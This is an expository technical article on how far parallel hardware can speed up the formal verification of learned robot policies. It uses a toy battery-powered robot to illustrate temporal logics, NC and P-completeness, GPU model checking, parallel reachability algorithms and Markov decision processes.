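# Parallel hardware and the speed of formally verifying learned controllers and agent policies

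## Temporal specifications, learned policies and the limits of parallel speed

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers, whereas testing checks only some of those cases. In model checking, the branch most relevant here, an algorithm does the whole proof automatically. *Parallel Model Checking Algorithms for Linear-time Temporal Logic*, by Barnat, Bloemen and colleagues, cites its use on hardware designs at Intel and IBM and on software at Microsoft. More recently, researchers have applied such methods to learned controllers, chiefly neural networks trained to control robots or vehicles.

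Proving that a learned policy meets a temporal specification takes a great deal of computing. The chips used to train neural networks contain thousands of small processors. How much faster a proof would finish if they all worked on it depends on whether the model is a list of states or a program that generates them, on the property being proved, and on how speedup is defined.

### Policies and closed loops

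A policy, or controller, maps what a system observes to its next action. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list common criticisms of the neural networks now used as policies: people cannot interpret them, they perform poorly in situations unlike their training, and small adversarial changes to an input can cause errors.

A policy alone has no behaviour over time, though. Whether a robot ever hits a wall depends also on the floor, the battery and the people in its way. The proof therefore has to be about the closed loop: the policy and its environment running together, with the output of each step as the input of the next. If s is the current state, o(s) what the robot observes of it, π the policy and d a disturbance outside the robot's control, the next state is

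s′ = f(s, π(o(s)), d),

where f describes the environment. With π fixed, only the disturbances remain open, and the proof has to cover every possible sequence of them.

A toy robot makes this concrete. It works in a corridor with four positions, 0 to 3, and its battery has three levels, 0 to 2. The charging dock is at position 0 and a shelf is at position 2. A robot at position 3 has run into a wall. On a full battery the policy drives the robot to the shelf and lifts a box, which uses up one level; on level 1 it drives the robot back to the dock to charge. Driving costs too little power to count, but at level 0 the robot cannot drive at all. The disturbance is a person who may step in front of the robot and block a move, in which case the robot stays where it is and keeps its charge. Writing each state as (position, battery), the closed loop has these twelve states:

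| State | Action under the policy | Next state | Next state if the person blocks the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | drive right | (1,2) | (0,2) |
| (1,2) | drive right | (2,2) | (1,2) |
| (2,2) | lift a box | (2,1) | – |
| (3,2) | drive left | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| (0,1) | charge | (0,2) | – |
| (1,1) | drive left | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| (2,1) | drive left | (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (3,1) | drive left | (2,1) | (3,1) |
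| (0,0) | charge | (0,1) | – |
| (1,0) | wait | (1,0) | – |
| (2,0) | wait | (2,0) | – |
| (3,0) | wait | (3,0) | – |

The twelve states and the eighteen possible steps between them form a state graph, formally called a Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of transitions, and a labelling of each state with the basic facts true in it. This example needs only two facts, *dock* (true at position 0) and *collision* (true at position 3). A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins at the initial state and follows transitions. Because runs are infinite, every state needs a successor, which is why the stranded robot in (1,0) has a step back to itself. If the robot starts at the dock with a full battery, in (0,2), it can visit only six of the twelve states. It cycles from (0,2) through (1,2), (2,2), (2,1), (1,1) and (0,1) back to (0,2), with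 possible delays on the way.

Before the policy is fixed, the model contains a transition for every action the robot could take in each state. The policy keeps one action per state and discards the rest. For the toy robot, a twelve-line table is enough to specify this. A neural policy does not come with such a table, so building one requires running the network on every state. If the observations are camera images or real-valued sensor readings, there may be no workable list of states.

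### Safety, recurrence and recoverability

Temporal logic is a notation for properties of behaviour over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its formulas combine basic facts with "not" (¬), "and", "or", and a handful of temporal operators, of which four do most of the work:

- X p holds at a step of a run if p holds at the next step.
- F p ("finally") holds if p holds now or at some later step.
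- G p ("globally") holds if p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") holds if q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that one.

A state graph satisfies an LTL formula if every run from the initial state does, and model checking means deciding this by algorithm. The safety property G ¬collision means that the robot never hits the wall. The toy robot satisfies it from (0,2) because no transition leads into position 3 from another position. The recurrence property GF dock means that at every step, the robot is at the dock then or at some later step, so it visits the dock infinitely often. The toy robot fails this property because the person may stand in front of it at position 1 and never leave, which gives the run (0,2), (1,2), (1,2), (1,2) and so on.

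Whether that failure matters depends on the specification. An engineer may add the assumption that no one blocks a corridor for ever, under which the robot passes. Or the engineer may want a weaker guarantee, that the robot can always still get home if people let it. LTL cannot express this, but computation tree logic (CTL) can, because it adds the quantifiers A ("on every run from here") and E ("on some run from here"). In CTL each quantifier stands directly in front of one temporal operator. *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2011) gives AG EF p as an example of a CTL formula and A(GF p ∧ F q) as one that breaks this rule. The recoverability property AG EF dock means that from every state the robot can reach, some continuation leads to the dock. It holds from (0,2) but fails from (1,0), where the robot is stranded. If a blocked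 move drained the battery by one level, the property would also fail from (0,2), since the robot could then run flat at position 1.

No LTL formula can replace AG EF dock. If we delete the toy robot's transition from (1,1) to (0,1), a robot in (1,1) stays there for ever. The deletion adds no new runs, so any LTL formula that held on every run before it still holds on every run after it. Recoverability held before the deletion but fails after it, so it cannot be equivalent to an LTL formula.

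The three properties also differ in what counts as a counterexample, which affects how a computer looks for one. A finite part of a run is enough to refute G ¬collision. Refuting GF dock takes an infinite run, which in a finite graph means a reachable cycle that avoids the dock. No single run can refute AG EF dock, so the checker has to find a reachable state and show that no path leads from it to the dock.

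Real specifications combine such pieces. In one example from the survey by Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and see the break room at least once. The survey also describes signal temporal logic, which extends LTL to real-valued quantities and time intervals. A formula in this logic can require a distance to stay above half a metre for the next ten seconds.

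### Work, depth and Amdahl's law

Two numbers describe the cost of a parallel computation. Its work W is the total number of operations. Its depth D is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2019), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, relate both to the running time T on p processors:

max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D.

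The left side holds because p processors can do at most p operations per step and adding processors cannot shorten a chain. The right side holds for a schedule that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready.

Adding up a list of numbers takes much more work than depth. One processor adds 1,048,576 numbers in about a million steps. A parallel program adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, which still takes about a million additions but has a depth of only 20. With 1,024 processors, the bound puts the time between about 1,024 and 1,044 steps, close to a 1,024-fold speedup. With a million processors, the time is about 20 steps, and adding more processors doesn't reduce it.

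A search of the toy robot's graph can start at (0,2) and, in each round, follow every transition out of the states it has just found. Each round finds exactly one new state, so the search needs five rounds to find all six states, and a second processor would have almost nothing to do. This limit applies to this search on this long, thin graph, and a different algorithm for the same question may have a smaller depth.

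Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, applies the same reasoning to a job of which a fixed fraction s is sequential. On p processors the speed-up is at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/p).

If 5% of the job is sequential, 16 processors give a speed-up of about 9, 100 give about 17 and 1,000 give about 19.6. Adding processors can never raise the speed-up above 20, because it doesn't shorten the sequential part. In a verifier, that part might be reading in the model or copying data from one memory to another.

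### NC and P-completeness

Amdahl's law applies to one program, whereas complexity theory covers every possible program for a problem and how the running time grows with the input size n. The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in time polynomial in n. The class NC contains those that a parallel machine can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time polynomial in log n, with a number of processors polynomial in n. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) defines NC formally using circuits with polynomially many logic gates, each with a bounded number of inputs, and depth O(logᵏ n) for some fixed k. For n equal to one billion, the base-2 logarithm is about 30 and its square is about 900. Summation is in NC, and every problem in NC is also in P.

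Almost everyone in the field thinks that some problems in P are not in NC, and the P-complete problems are the reason. A problem is P-complete if it lies in P and every problem in P reduces to it by a translation that is itself highly parallel. An NC algorithm for one P-complete problem would therefore yield one for everything in P, which *Sub-polynomial parameterized complexity of k-core* (2026) describes as "widely believed to be false". The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. A gate can't be evaluated until the gates that feed it have been, and nobody knows a general way to avoid working through a long chain of them in order. Another example is finding the k-core of a network, which is what remains after repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than k neighbours until there are no more to delete. Each deletion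 can leave other nodes with too few neighbours, so one deletion can lead to others across the whole network. CTL model checking is also P-complete when both the formula and the graph can grow.

P-complete problems are often called "inherently sequential", which overstates the theorem, partly because nobody has proved that NC and P differ. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different classes. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and NC and P are two of those.

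Problems are sometimes shown to be in NC decades after they were first studied. Bipartite matching asks whether, say, n workers can be paired with n jobs that they are able to do. Theorists have known a fast parallel algorithm that uses random bits since the 1980s. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that five authors removed the need for randomness in June 2026. This gives little hope for the P-complete problems, because nobody had shown matching to be P-complete and the result did not change the status of the rest of P.

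The theory is of limited practical use because membership in NC is a very strict requirement. An algorithm that takes √n parallel steps does not qualify, yet when n is a trillion it would replace a trillion steps with a million. Theorists call a gain by some fixed power of n a polynomial speed-up, and P-completeness alone does not rule one out. Blin, Couto and colleagues (2026) note in *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Graph Degeneracy and k-Core Decomposition* that it is still unknown whether any polynomial speed-up exists for the circuit value problem, though they think one is unlikely. The theory also assumes that the number of processors grows with the input, whereas a real machine has far fewer processors than a large graph has states. Barnat and colleagues make this point in defence of parallel depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing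 up. The strict, fixed-order form of the problem is P-complete, but looser versions show good speed-ups in practice. Such speed-ups on graphs of a thousand to a hundred million nodes do not contradict the theorem.

### What a GPU does well and badly

A graphics processing unit (GPU) gets its speed from applying one instruction to many pieces of data at once. *The fast and the capacious*, a paper on the GPU program GPUexplore 3.0, describes two NVIDIA cards with 4,608 and 5,120 cores. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads share a program counter and so move through the program in lock-step. If only some threads in a warp meet the condition at a branch, the whole warp steps through both alternatives, with part of it idle each time. Memory access is a bigger problem, because the card's main memory is slow to respond. One fetch can serve a whole warp if its threads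 read neighbouring addresses, but scattered reads require more fetches. Matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the evaluation of a neural network, suits this design very well. Exploring a state graph suits it badly, because the successors of a state may lie anywhere in memory and the program must look up each one in a large table to see whether it is new.

GPUexplore 3.0 explores up to 144 million states per second on one GPU, against 20 million for LTSmin on 32 CPU cores. This is about a sevenfold speedup from a chip with over a hundred times as many cores, though each core is much simpler. Earlier tools ran only part of the search on the GPU and lost much of the benefit to copying data between the GPU and the CPU and to the steps that stayed on the CPU, as Amdahl's law would predict.

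A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Two independent copies of the toy robot have 144 joint states, and ten copies have about 62 billion. A GPU processing 144 million states per second would take about seven minutes to cover them all. Storing each state in eight bytes would require almost 500 gigabytes, but the card with more memory had 32 gigabytes.

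### Three meanings of "faster verification"

Hardware can speed up verification by finishing the same proof sooner, handling a larger system in the same time, or checking more systems at once. These gains are easy to confuse, and hardware that provides one may not provide the others.

An engineer with one policy, one property and a deadline needs verification to finish sooner. Because the job is fixed, its depth and sequential fraction limit how much parallel hardware can shorten the wait, and the theorems about NC bear most directly on this case.

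Parallel processors offer a larger gain when they are used to verify a larger system in the same time than when they are used to verify the same system faster. Suppose that a proof takes an hour on one processor, and three minutes of it are sequential. A hundred processors would finish it in about three and a half minutes, a 17-fold gain. If they ran for the full hour, they could do a hundred times as much of the parallel part, provided that the sequential part still took three minutes for the larger system. Even a hundred times as many states, however, allows for only six more yes-or-no variables in a program, or fewer than two extra toy robots in the joint system.

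The easiest gain from parallel hardware is checking more systems at once. Suppose a team wants to check a thousand versions of a policy, saved at different points in training. The proofs are independent, so a thousand machines can finish all of them in the time the slowest one takes, even if the underlying problem is P-complete. Each proof still takes as long as it would alone, unless it can itself be split into independent cases, as happens in some neural network verifiers. More machines can then shorten a single proof, as long as there are enough cases to occupy them.

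## Theorems on models listed state by state

Two theorems describe how well CTL model checking parallelises on a model that lists every state and every step, as the toy robot's table does. The problem has two inputs, a state graph and a formula. It is P-complete in its joint complexity, which measures the computing resources needed when both inputs can grow. If the formula stays fixed and only the state graph can grow, the measure is called system complexity or program complexity, and the problem is in NC.

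### When the formula can grow

Beyersdorff and colleagues worked out the joint complexity for every set of CTL operators. When formulas may use negation freely, the problem is P-complete for every nonempty set, so even a logic whose only temporal operator is EX ("on some run, at the next step") is as hard as full CTL. They then allowed negation only in front of parts that contain no temporal operator, as in AG ¬collision. Under this restriction, the problem becomes easier for formulas that use only EX and EF, or only AX and AG. It stays P-complete for every other nonempty set of operators.

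The two easier families are complete for LOGCFL, the class of problems that reduce to parsing a context-free language (one with nested structure, such as correctly matched brackets). These problems are in NC, and a parallel machine with polynomially many processors can solve them in O(log² n) time.

Of the toy robot's three properties, only safety, AG ¬collision, belongs to an easy family. Recurrence, written in CTL as AG AF dock, uses AF, which is in neither family. Recoverability, AG EF dock, combines AG from one family with EF from the other.

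A nondeterministic machine can prove a formula that uses only EX and EF by guessing the proof. At an "or" it picks a side, at EX it picks a successor, and at EF it picks a state further along some path. At an "and" it puts one side on a stack while it proves the other. It visits each part of the formula at most once, so the proof is no longer than the formula. If the formula uses only AX and AG, the machine guesses a refutation in the same way. If a formula mixes the two kinds of operator, whatever follows an AX has to hold at every successor, and each successor may need a different guess afterwards, so the number of guesses can multiply at every step.

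To prove that the mixture is P-hard, Beyersdorff and colleagues turn the run of an alternating Turing machine into a state graph. This idealised computer branches as it runs. At a "some" step it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at an "every" step it accepts only if all of them do. Alternating machines with memory logarithmic in the size of their input solve exactly the problems in P, and so little memory allows only polynomially many configurations. The construction has four steps:

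1. Make one state for each pair of a configuration and a step number.
2. Add a transition from (c, j) to (c′, j + 1) whenever the machine can go from configuration c to c′ in one step.
3. Label the accepting configurations at the last step with a fact t.
4. Write a formula with one operator per step of the machine, EX for a "some" step and AX for an "every" step. A four-step run gives EX AX EX AX t.

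The formula holds at the machine's starting configuration exactly when the machine accepts. The translation can be computed with a high degree of parallelism, as a proof of P-completeness requires. If negation is allowed anywhere in a formula, the construction needs only EX, because AX p means the same as ¬EX ¬p.

*The model checking fingerprints of CTL operators* (Krebs, Meier and Mundhenk, 2015) refined the classification by also restricting "and", "or" and "not". If EX is the only temporal operator and "or" is the only connective, the problem is complete for NL, a class inside LOGCFL. Allowing "and" makes it LOGCFL-complete, and allowing "not" makes it P-complete. The operator EU ("on some run, until") is P-complete even without connectives. The proof arranges the graph so that a single path can visit both successors of an "every" state in turn, which lets an operator about one run express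 a condition on both.

In the four-step construction, the formula is as long as the machine's run. If the machine takes n² steps on an input of n symbols, an input of 1,000 symbols gives a formula with a million operators. Engineers don't write robot specifications that long. Beyersdorff and colleagues are pessimistic about parallelism only where joint complexity is relevant, and they note that in applications the state graph is usually much bigger than the formula.

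### When the formula stays the same

Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (1999) proved in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* that the system complexity of CTL is NL-complete. The same holds for CTL*, which contains both CTL and LTL. NL is the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with memory logarithmic in the input size. The standard example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given node to another. NL lies inside LOGCFL and therefore inside NC.

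One half of the proof is immediate. The formula EF goal never changes and expresses reachability, so checking a fixed formula is at least as hard as reachability. It is also no harder, because each CTL operator comes down to a reachability question:

- EX p needs only a look at the successors of each state.
- EF p holds where some path leads to a state with p.
- E[p U q] holds where some path leads to a state with q after deleting every state that has neither p nor q.
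- EG p holds where, after deleting every state without p, some path leads to a cycle.
- The operators that begin with A follow by negation. AG p is ¬EF ¬p, for example, and AF p is ¬EG ¬p.

A checker can evaluate a formula from the inside out. It evaluates the innermost temporal operator at every state, records the result as a new basic fact, and moves on to the next operator. Each operator can be evaluated only after the one inside it, so checking a formula with m operators has at most m times the depth of answering a single reachability question.

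Repeated squaring answers that question with little depth. Let R be a table with a row and a column for each of the n states, with a 1 wherever the row's state can get to the column's state in at most one step. Multiplying R by itself, with "and" for multiplication and "or" for addition, gives the pairs at most two steps apart. Squaring again gives four steps, then eight. A shortest path in a graph of n states has fewer than n steps, so about log₂ n squarings find every reachable pair. Each entry of a squared table is an "or" over n possible halfway states, and a parallel machine can evaluate that in pairs with depth log₂ n, just as it adds up a list. The depth for the whole formula is therefore about

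m · (log₂ n)².

This expression reconciles the two theorems. If m stays the same while n grows, the depth is polylogarithmic and the problem is in NC. In the alternating-machine construction, m grows polynomially with the input, so the depth does too.

The algorithm in the proof by Kupferman and colleagues evaluates a formula from the outside inwards, and recomputes intermediate answers instead of storing them. It needs memory proportional to m·log²(mn). With ten operators and a million states, that is about 5,400 bits, ignoring constant factors, whereas storing one truth value per state takes a million bits. The algorithm does a great deal of recomputation, and Kupferman and colleagues note that a practical version would have to store results as it goes.

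### Recoverability on twelve states

Checking AG EF dock on the toy robot takes two passes. The inner part, EF dock, holds at every state from which some path leads to position 0. The starting table of one-step paths identifies four such states: the three at the dock, and (1,1), which is one step away. The first squaring adds (2,1). The second covers paths of up to four steps and adds (2,2), (3,1), (1,2) and (3,2). More squarings add nothing. EF dock holds at these nine states and fails at (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), where the robot has no charge.

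The checker records this answer as a new fact, *recoverable*, and then has to check AG recoverable. This holds at (0,2) if every state reachable from there is recoverable. The farthest state the robot can reach from (0,2) is (0,1), five steps away, so a third squaring is enough. The row for (0,2) then has a 1 at exactly the six states of the robot's delivery cycle. All six are recoverable, so the property holds. EF and AG can share one table because neither deletes states from the graph. EG and EU delete states first, so they need their own tables.

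Three squarings replace nine rounds of search, four backwards from the dock and five forwards from (0,2). But each squaring of a 12 × 12 table combines 12³ = 1,728 pairs of bits, while a search covers only twelve states and eighteen transitions.

### The cost in operations

This imbalance gets much worse as the graph grows. For a million states, two million transitions and a formula of length 10, the depth is about 10 × 20² = 4,000, since log₂ of a million is about 20. But a single squaring by the ordinary method needs 10¹⁸ operations, and each reachability question takes 20 squarings. The table has 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. A sequential search can answer the same reachability question in about three million operations, and Kupferman and colleagues give a sequential algorithm for CTL that runs in time linear in the size of the graph and in the length of the formula.

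Nearly seven trillion processors would have to share the squarings to match the speed of one processor running the search. The larger GPU described earlier has 5,120 cores. Faster methods of matrix multiplication reduce the exponent from 3 to below 2.371339. Ignoring their very large constant factors, one squaring would then take roughly 10¹⁴ operations, and matching the search would still require billions of processors.

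Membership in NC therefore proves that a long chain of dependent steps can be avoided, but it gives no usable way of avoiding one. Whether a real checker needs to avoid such a chain depends on the shape of the graph. The number of rounds in a breadth-first search equals the number of steps from the start to the farthest state. In the worst case, a graph shaped like one long corridor, this is nearly n. But many state graphs are large because they combine many components, and these graphs can be wide and shallow. Suppose ten toy robots start from the dock at the same time, each with its own person who may block it. They can reach 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, joint states. A robot can wait at the dock for as long as it is blocked, so all of these states are at most five steps from the start. The search needs five rounds, and the last round finds about 51 million new states, which is enough parallel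 work for a GPU. For a graph like this, the theorems about worst-case depth have little bearing on speed.

### Reachability with less work

For long, thin graphs, theorists have looked for algorithms that need fewer rounds than a search, which can take up to n, and fewer operations than a squaring, which takes n³. Fineman (2017), in *Nearly Work-Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Digraph Reachability*, wrote that there were essentially no good parallel algorithms for even the most basic problems on directed graphs. His algorithm was the first to reduce the depth below n, to about n^(2/3), while keeping the work close to that of a sequential search. Jambulapati, Liu and Sidford (2019), in *Parallel Reachability in Almost Linear Work and Square Root Depth*, lowered the depth to about √n.

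Both methods add shortcuts to the graph. A shortcut is a direct edge from one state to another that it could already reach by a longer path, so adding it doesn't change which states are reachable. According to *Better Diameter Bounds for Efficient Shortcuts and a Structural Criterion for Constructiveness* (2026), shortcuts are the main idea behind all known parallel algorithms for the problem. A simple approach is to pick about √n of the n states at random and add a shortcut from one sampled state to another wherever a path exists. For a million states, this means about a thousand sampled states and at most a million shortcuts. Any long path is likely to pass through a sampled state soon after it begins and another shortly before it ends, and one shortcut replaces the stretch between them. A breadth-first search of the enlarged graph then needs only about √n rounds, up to a logarithmic factor.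 It is difficult to find out which sampled states can reach which others without doing far more work than the search saves. Fineman and his successors solved this problem with more careful constructions.

*Parallel Reachability and Shortest Paths on Non-sparse Digraphs* (Ashvinkumar, Bernstein and colleagues, May 2026) reduced the depth below √n for graphs with many edges. The depth is n^0.136 when the number of edges is close to n². A closed loop with a fixed policy usually has far fewer transitions, because only the disturbances branch; the toy robot has 1.5 per state. The table below gives the depth for a million states and two million transitions, leaving out logarithmic and other slowly growing factors for the shortcut methods.

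| Method | Work | Depth | Depth in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | linear | up to n | up to 1,000,000 |
| Fineman | nearly linear | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Jambulapati and colleagues | nearly linear | n^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Ashvinkumar and colleagues | nearly linear | n^0.865 / m^0.365, for m transitions | 780 |
| Repeated squaring | n³ log n | log² n | 400 |

Three million operations at a depth of 1,000 would occupy about 3,000 processors, roughly the number in a GPU. But each omitted factor of log n is 20 in this example, so a few of them would cancel the gain.

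*Õ(1)-Depth Parallel Reachability Faster than Transitive Closure* (Kogan and Parter, 2026) keeps the depth polylogarithmic and reduces the work instead. All earlier methods with such low depth computed the transitive closure, the full list of reachable pairs that squaring produces. A theorem by William Hesse had made this seem unavoidable, because it showed that some sparse graphs need nearly n² shortcuts before all their paths become short. Kogan and Parter showed that even a very large set of shortcuts can take less work to find than the full list. If T is the number of reachable pairs, their algorithm does about T^1.186 operations.

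T is as large as possible when the toy robot can always get back to the dock and recharge fully. Every state it can reach from the start then has a path back to the start, so any reachable state can reach any other, and T is the square of the number of reachable states. With T = n², the algorithm takes about n^2.37 work, which is no better than squaring with fast matrix multiplication. The algorithm helps most on graphs where runs move into separate regions and do not come back, but recoverability tends to fail on those graphs.

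### Small automata for LTL formulas

Checking an LTL formula also reduces to reachability. The checker translates the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts an infinite run if reading it can take the machine through a marked state infinitely often. It then combines the state graph and the automaton into a product graph, where each node pairs a system state with an automaton state. The system violates the formula exactly when the product has a reachable cycle through a node whose automaton state is marked.

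For GF dock, an automaton with two states is enough. It can move at any step from the first state to the second, marked state, where it can remain only while the robot is away from the dock, so a run that stays there forever is one in which the robot never returns. In the product, the pair of (1,2) and the marked state has a transition to itself, because the person may block the robot, and repeating that transition forever violates GF dock. Finding such a loop takes two reachability checks, one for a path from the start to the marked pair and one for a path from that pair back to itself.

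The formula affects the depth only through the size of the automaton. If the automaton has a states, the product has at most a·n nodes and the depth is about log²(a·n). In the worst case, however, a grows exponentially with the length of the formula, and LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete when both the model and the formula count as input. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists believe that it is much larger than P.

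Standard LTL formulas translate into automata far smaller than the worst case. Barnat and colleagues report on 55 formulas that Dwyer and colleagues had defined as common patterns. The patterns combine 11 intentions, such as "this never happens" or "this always follows that", with five scopes, such as "before" or "between" certain events. The formulas have 16.75 symbols on average and at most 40. For a formula of L symbols, the general bound on the number of automaton states grows as L·2^L, which is about 2.2 million for 17 symbols. The translation tool Spot produced automata with 3.945 states on average and at most 13. For a system with a million states, a four-state automaton raises the depth from about 400 to about 480.

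This is good evidence that single requirements are small, but a full specification joins many of them. Requirements joined by "and" can be checked on separate machines, because a system satisfies "A and B" exactly when it satisfies each. Assumptions about the environment are harder to separate, because every guarantee that relies on an assumption must include it in its formula, as in "If nobody blocks a corridor forever, the robot returns to the dock infinitely often." A specification with a dozen such assumptions could need a much larger automaton than any in the survey.

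### Depth-first search

The known LTL algorithms with linear running time find cycles by depth-first search. In the 1980s, John Reif proved by a reduction from the circuit value problem that the fixed-order form of this search is P-complete. In that form, the search always takes the first outgoing transition that leads to an unvisited state, and the problem is to decide which of two states it finishes with first. The common claim that LTL model checking resists parallelism rests on this result, which covers only the fixed-order form.

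The proof depends on the fixed order. A checker looking for a cycle can take transitions in any order, which makes the search easier to parallelise. *Parallel Complexity of Depth-First-Search and Maximal path in restricted graph classes* (Chauhan, Datta and Praveen, 2025) reviews the known results for this unordered search. A reduction to minimum-weight matching gives a fast randomised parallel algorithm. Fast deterministic parallel algorithms exist for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, and the paper extends them to graphs that can be drawn without crossings on a surface with a bounded number of holes. For general graphs, the deterministic algorithm it describes uses n^O(log n) processors. With an exponent of 20, a million states would require 10¹²⁰ processors.

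Their survey predates the June 2026 proof that bipartite matching is in NC. The reduction from depth-first search needs minimum-weight matching. If the new method also handles small whole-number weights, depth-first search is also in NC.

LTL checking is in NC whatever the outcome. Barnat and colleagues note that finding a graph's strongly connected components, the groups of states that can all reach one another, is in NC because it can be done by transitive closure. A system violates its formula exactly when the product has a reachable component that contains a cycle and a marked state, so Reif's theorem limits only one method of finding cycles. Transitive closure takes too much work on large graphs, as shown above, so practical checkers use either looser parallel versions of depth-first search or breadth-first methods that can take more than linear work. Checking safety properties does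 not require this choice, because a plain breadth-first search finds any reachable collision in linear work.

Depth-first search can also generate the graph as it goes and stop at the first violation, an advantage that complexity classes do not capture. This helps engineers find bugs, but proving that there are none requires searching every reachable state.

### Choosing a policy and checking one

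In all these examples the policy is fixed. Without a fixed policy, an engineer may want to know whether the robot can choose actions that get it to the dock whatever the people around it do. Where the robot moves, it must be able to succeed from at least one successor state, and where a person moves, it must be able to succeed from every successor. "Some" and "every" alternate along the path, as they do in an alternating Turing machine, and the problem is P-complete.

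Kupferman and colleagues show that this holds even for a fixed formula. They express the problem in the μ-calculus, a logic in which a formula can refer to itself. Such a formula can switch between "some" and "every" as many times as the graph requires, whereas a CTL formula is limited to the switches written into it. Once the robot's policy is fixed, only the people have choices, so the question becomes whether any run avoids the dock for ever. Answering it means searching for a reachable cycle, a problem in NC.

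A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent chooses an action in each state and fixed probabilities determine the next state. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete, whether the agent minimizes total cost over a set number of steps, total cost with later costs discounted, or long-run average cost. All three versions have very fast parallel algorithms when each action has only one possible outcome.

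A circuit of "and" and "or" gates shows why choice and chance are hard in combination. Each "or" gate becomes a state where the agent chooses one of the gate's inputs, and each "and" gate becomes a state where a coin toss chooses. The agent starts at the output and moves back through the gates until it reaches an input of the circuit. It can guarantee reaching a true input exactly when the circuit's output is true, because an "and" gate is safe only if both of its inputs are. Finding the best policy therefore evaluates the circuit. Without the coin tosses, only the "or" gates remain, and the agent just needs a path to a true input.

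With a fixed policy there are only coin tosses, and the process becomes a Markov chain. The probability of ever reaching a goal then solves a system of linear equations, one per state. Suppose that the person blocks each of the toy robot's moves with probability 0.1, and that a blocked move costs one level of battery. Write x(s) for the probability that the robot gets back to the dock from state s. For a robot that has left the dock,

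x(1,1) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · x(1,0)
x(2,1) = 0.9 · x(1,1) + 0.1 · x(2,0)
x(2,2) = x(2,1)
x(1,2) = 0.9 · x(2,2) + 0.1 · x(1,1).

The robot is stranded at (1,0) and (2,0). The equation for a stranded state is x = x, which any number satisfies, so a solver first uses reachability to find the states with no path to the goal and sets their values to 0. Solving the remaining equations gives 0.9 for x(1,1), 0.81 for x(2,1) and x(2,2), and 0.819 for x(1,2). A robot that reaches position 1 with a full battery therefore ends up stranded about 18% of the time.

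Theorists have known since the 1970s how to solve n linear equations in depth O(log² n) with polynomially many processors, so the problem is in NC. As with reachability, the low-depth method does far more work than is feasible for a large sparse model. Practical tools usually start from a guess and improve it in repeated sweeps over all the states. Each sweep parallelises well, but the number of sweeps depends on the chain.

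Adding probabilities can also change whether a property holds. In the original model, where a blocked robot keeps its charge, GF dock failed. If the person blocks each move with probability 0.1, the chance of being blocked forever is zero. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits every state in that set infinitely often. For the toy robot, that set is its delivery cycle, which includes the dock, so GF dock holds with probability 1. An engineer who can justify the probabilities may not need the extra assumption about blocked corridors.

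Real policies often observe only part of the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that finding an optimal policy under this limitation is PSPACE-complete. Checking a given policy is no harder than under full observation if the policy acts on its current observation alone, because the closed loop is still a Markov chain over the same states. If the policy has memory, the memory's contents become part of the state, and the chain can grow enormously.

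The difficulty of a problem also depends on how an engineer writes it down. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) covers both evaluating policies and deciding whether a good one exists, for several types of policy and several ways of representing the process. Its results range from classes inside NC, such as NL, up to exponential space. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and colleagues proved that finding an optimal policy for a given number of steps is EXPTIME-complete if the input gives that number in binary, so the problem provably needs exponential time in the worst case. A million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down, and each further digit doubles the number of steps the policy has to cover.

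## Theorems on models described by programs or neural networks

The theorems about listed models give bounds in terms of n, the number of states. But a learned system is described by a simulator or a set of equations for its environment and a file of weights for its policy, not by a list of states. A system with k bits of state can be in up to 2^k states, a growth that verification researchers call state explosion. An algorithm that takes time proportional to n can therefore take time exponential in k.

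### Concurrent programs

Kupferman and colleagues studied concurrent programs, in which each process has its own small table of states and steps. Processes that share an action must take it together, while the others stay where they are. Ten toy robots can be described by ten twelve-line tables, but they have 62 billion joint states. CTL and CTL* model checking is PSPACE-complete in the size of the tables, even for a fixed formula. When the graph of states is written out in full, the problem for a fixed formula is in NL.

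The memory-saving algorithm described earlier shows that polynomial memory is enough. It uses about m·log²(mn) bits for a formula of length m, ignoring constant factors. With n = 2^k this becomes

m · (k + log₂ m)²,

or about 107,000 bits for a formula of length 10 and a program with 100 bits of state. That is 13 kilobytes for a graph of 10³⁰ states. The algorithm can be so frugal because it never holds the graph. To find out whether one state can reach another within 2^j steps, it tries every possible halfway state and repeats the test on each half, with 2^(j−1) steps allowed. The tests nest at most about k deep, and each level has to remember only a few states of k bits, which accounts for the k². The program itself supplies the individual steps. The price is time, because each of the k levels may have to try 2^k halfway states.

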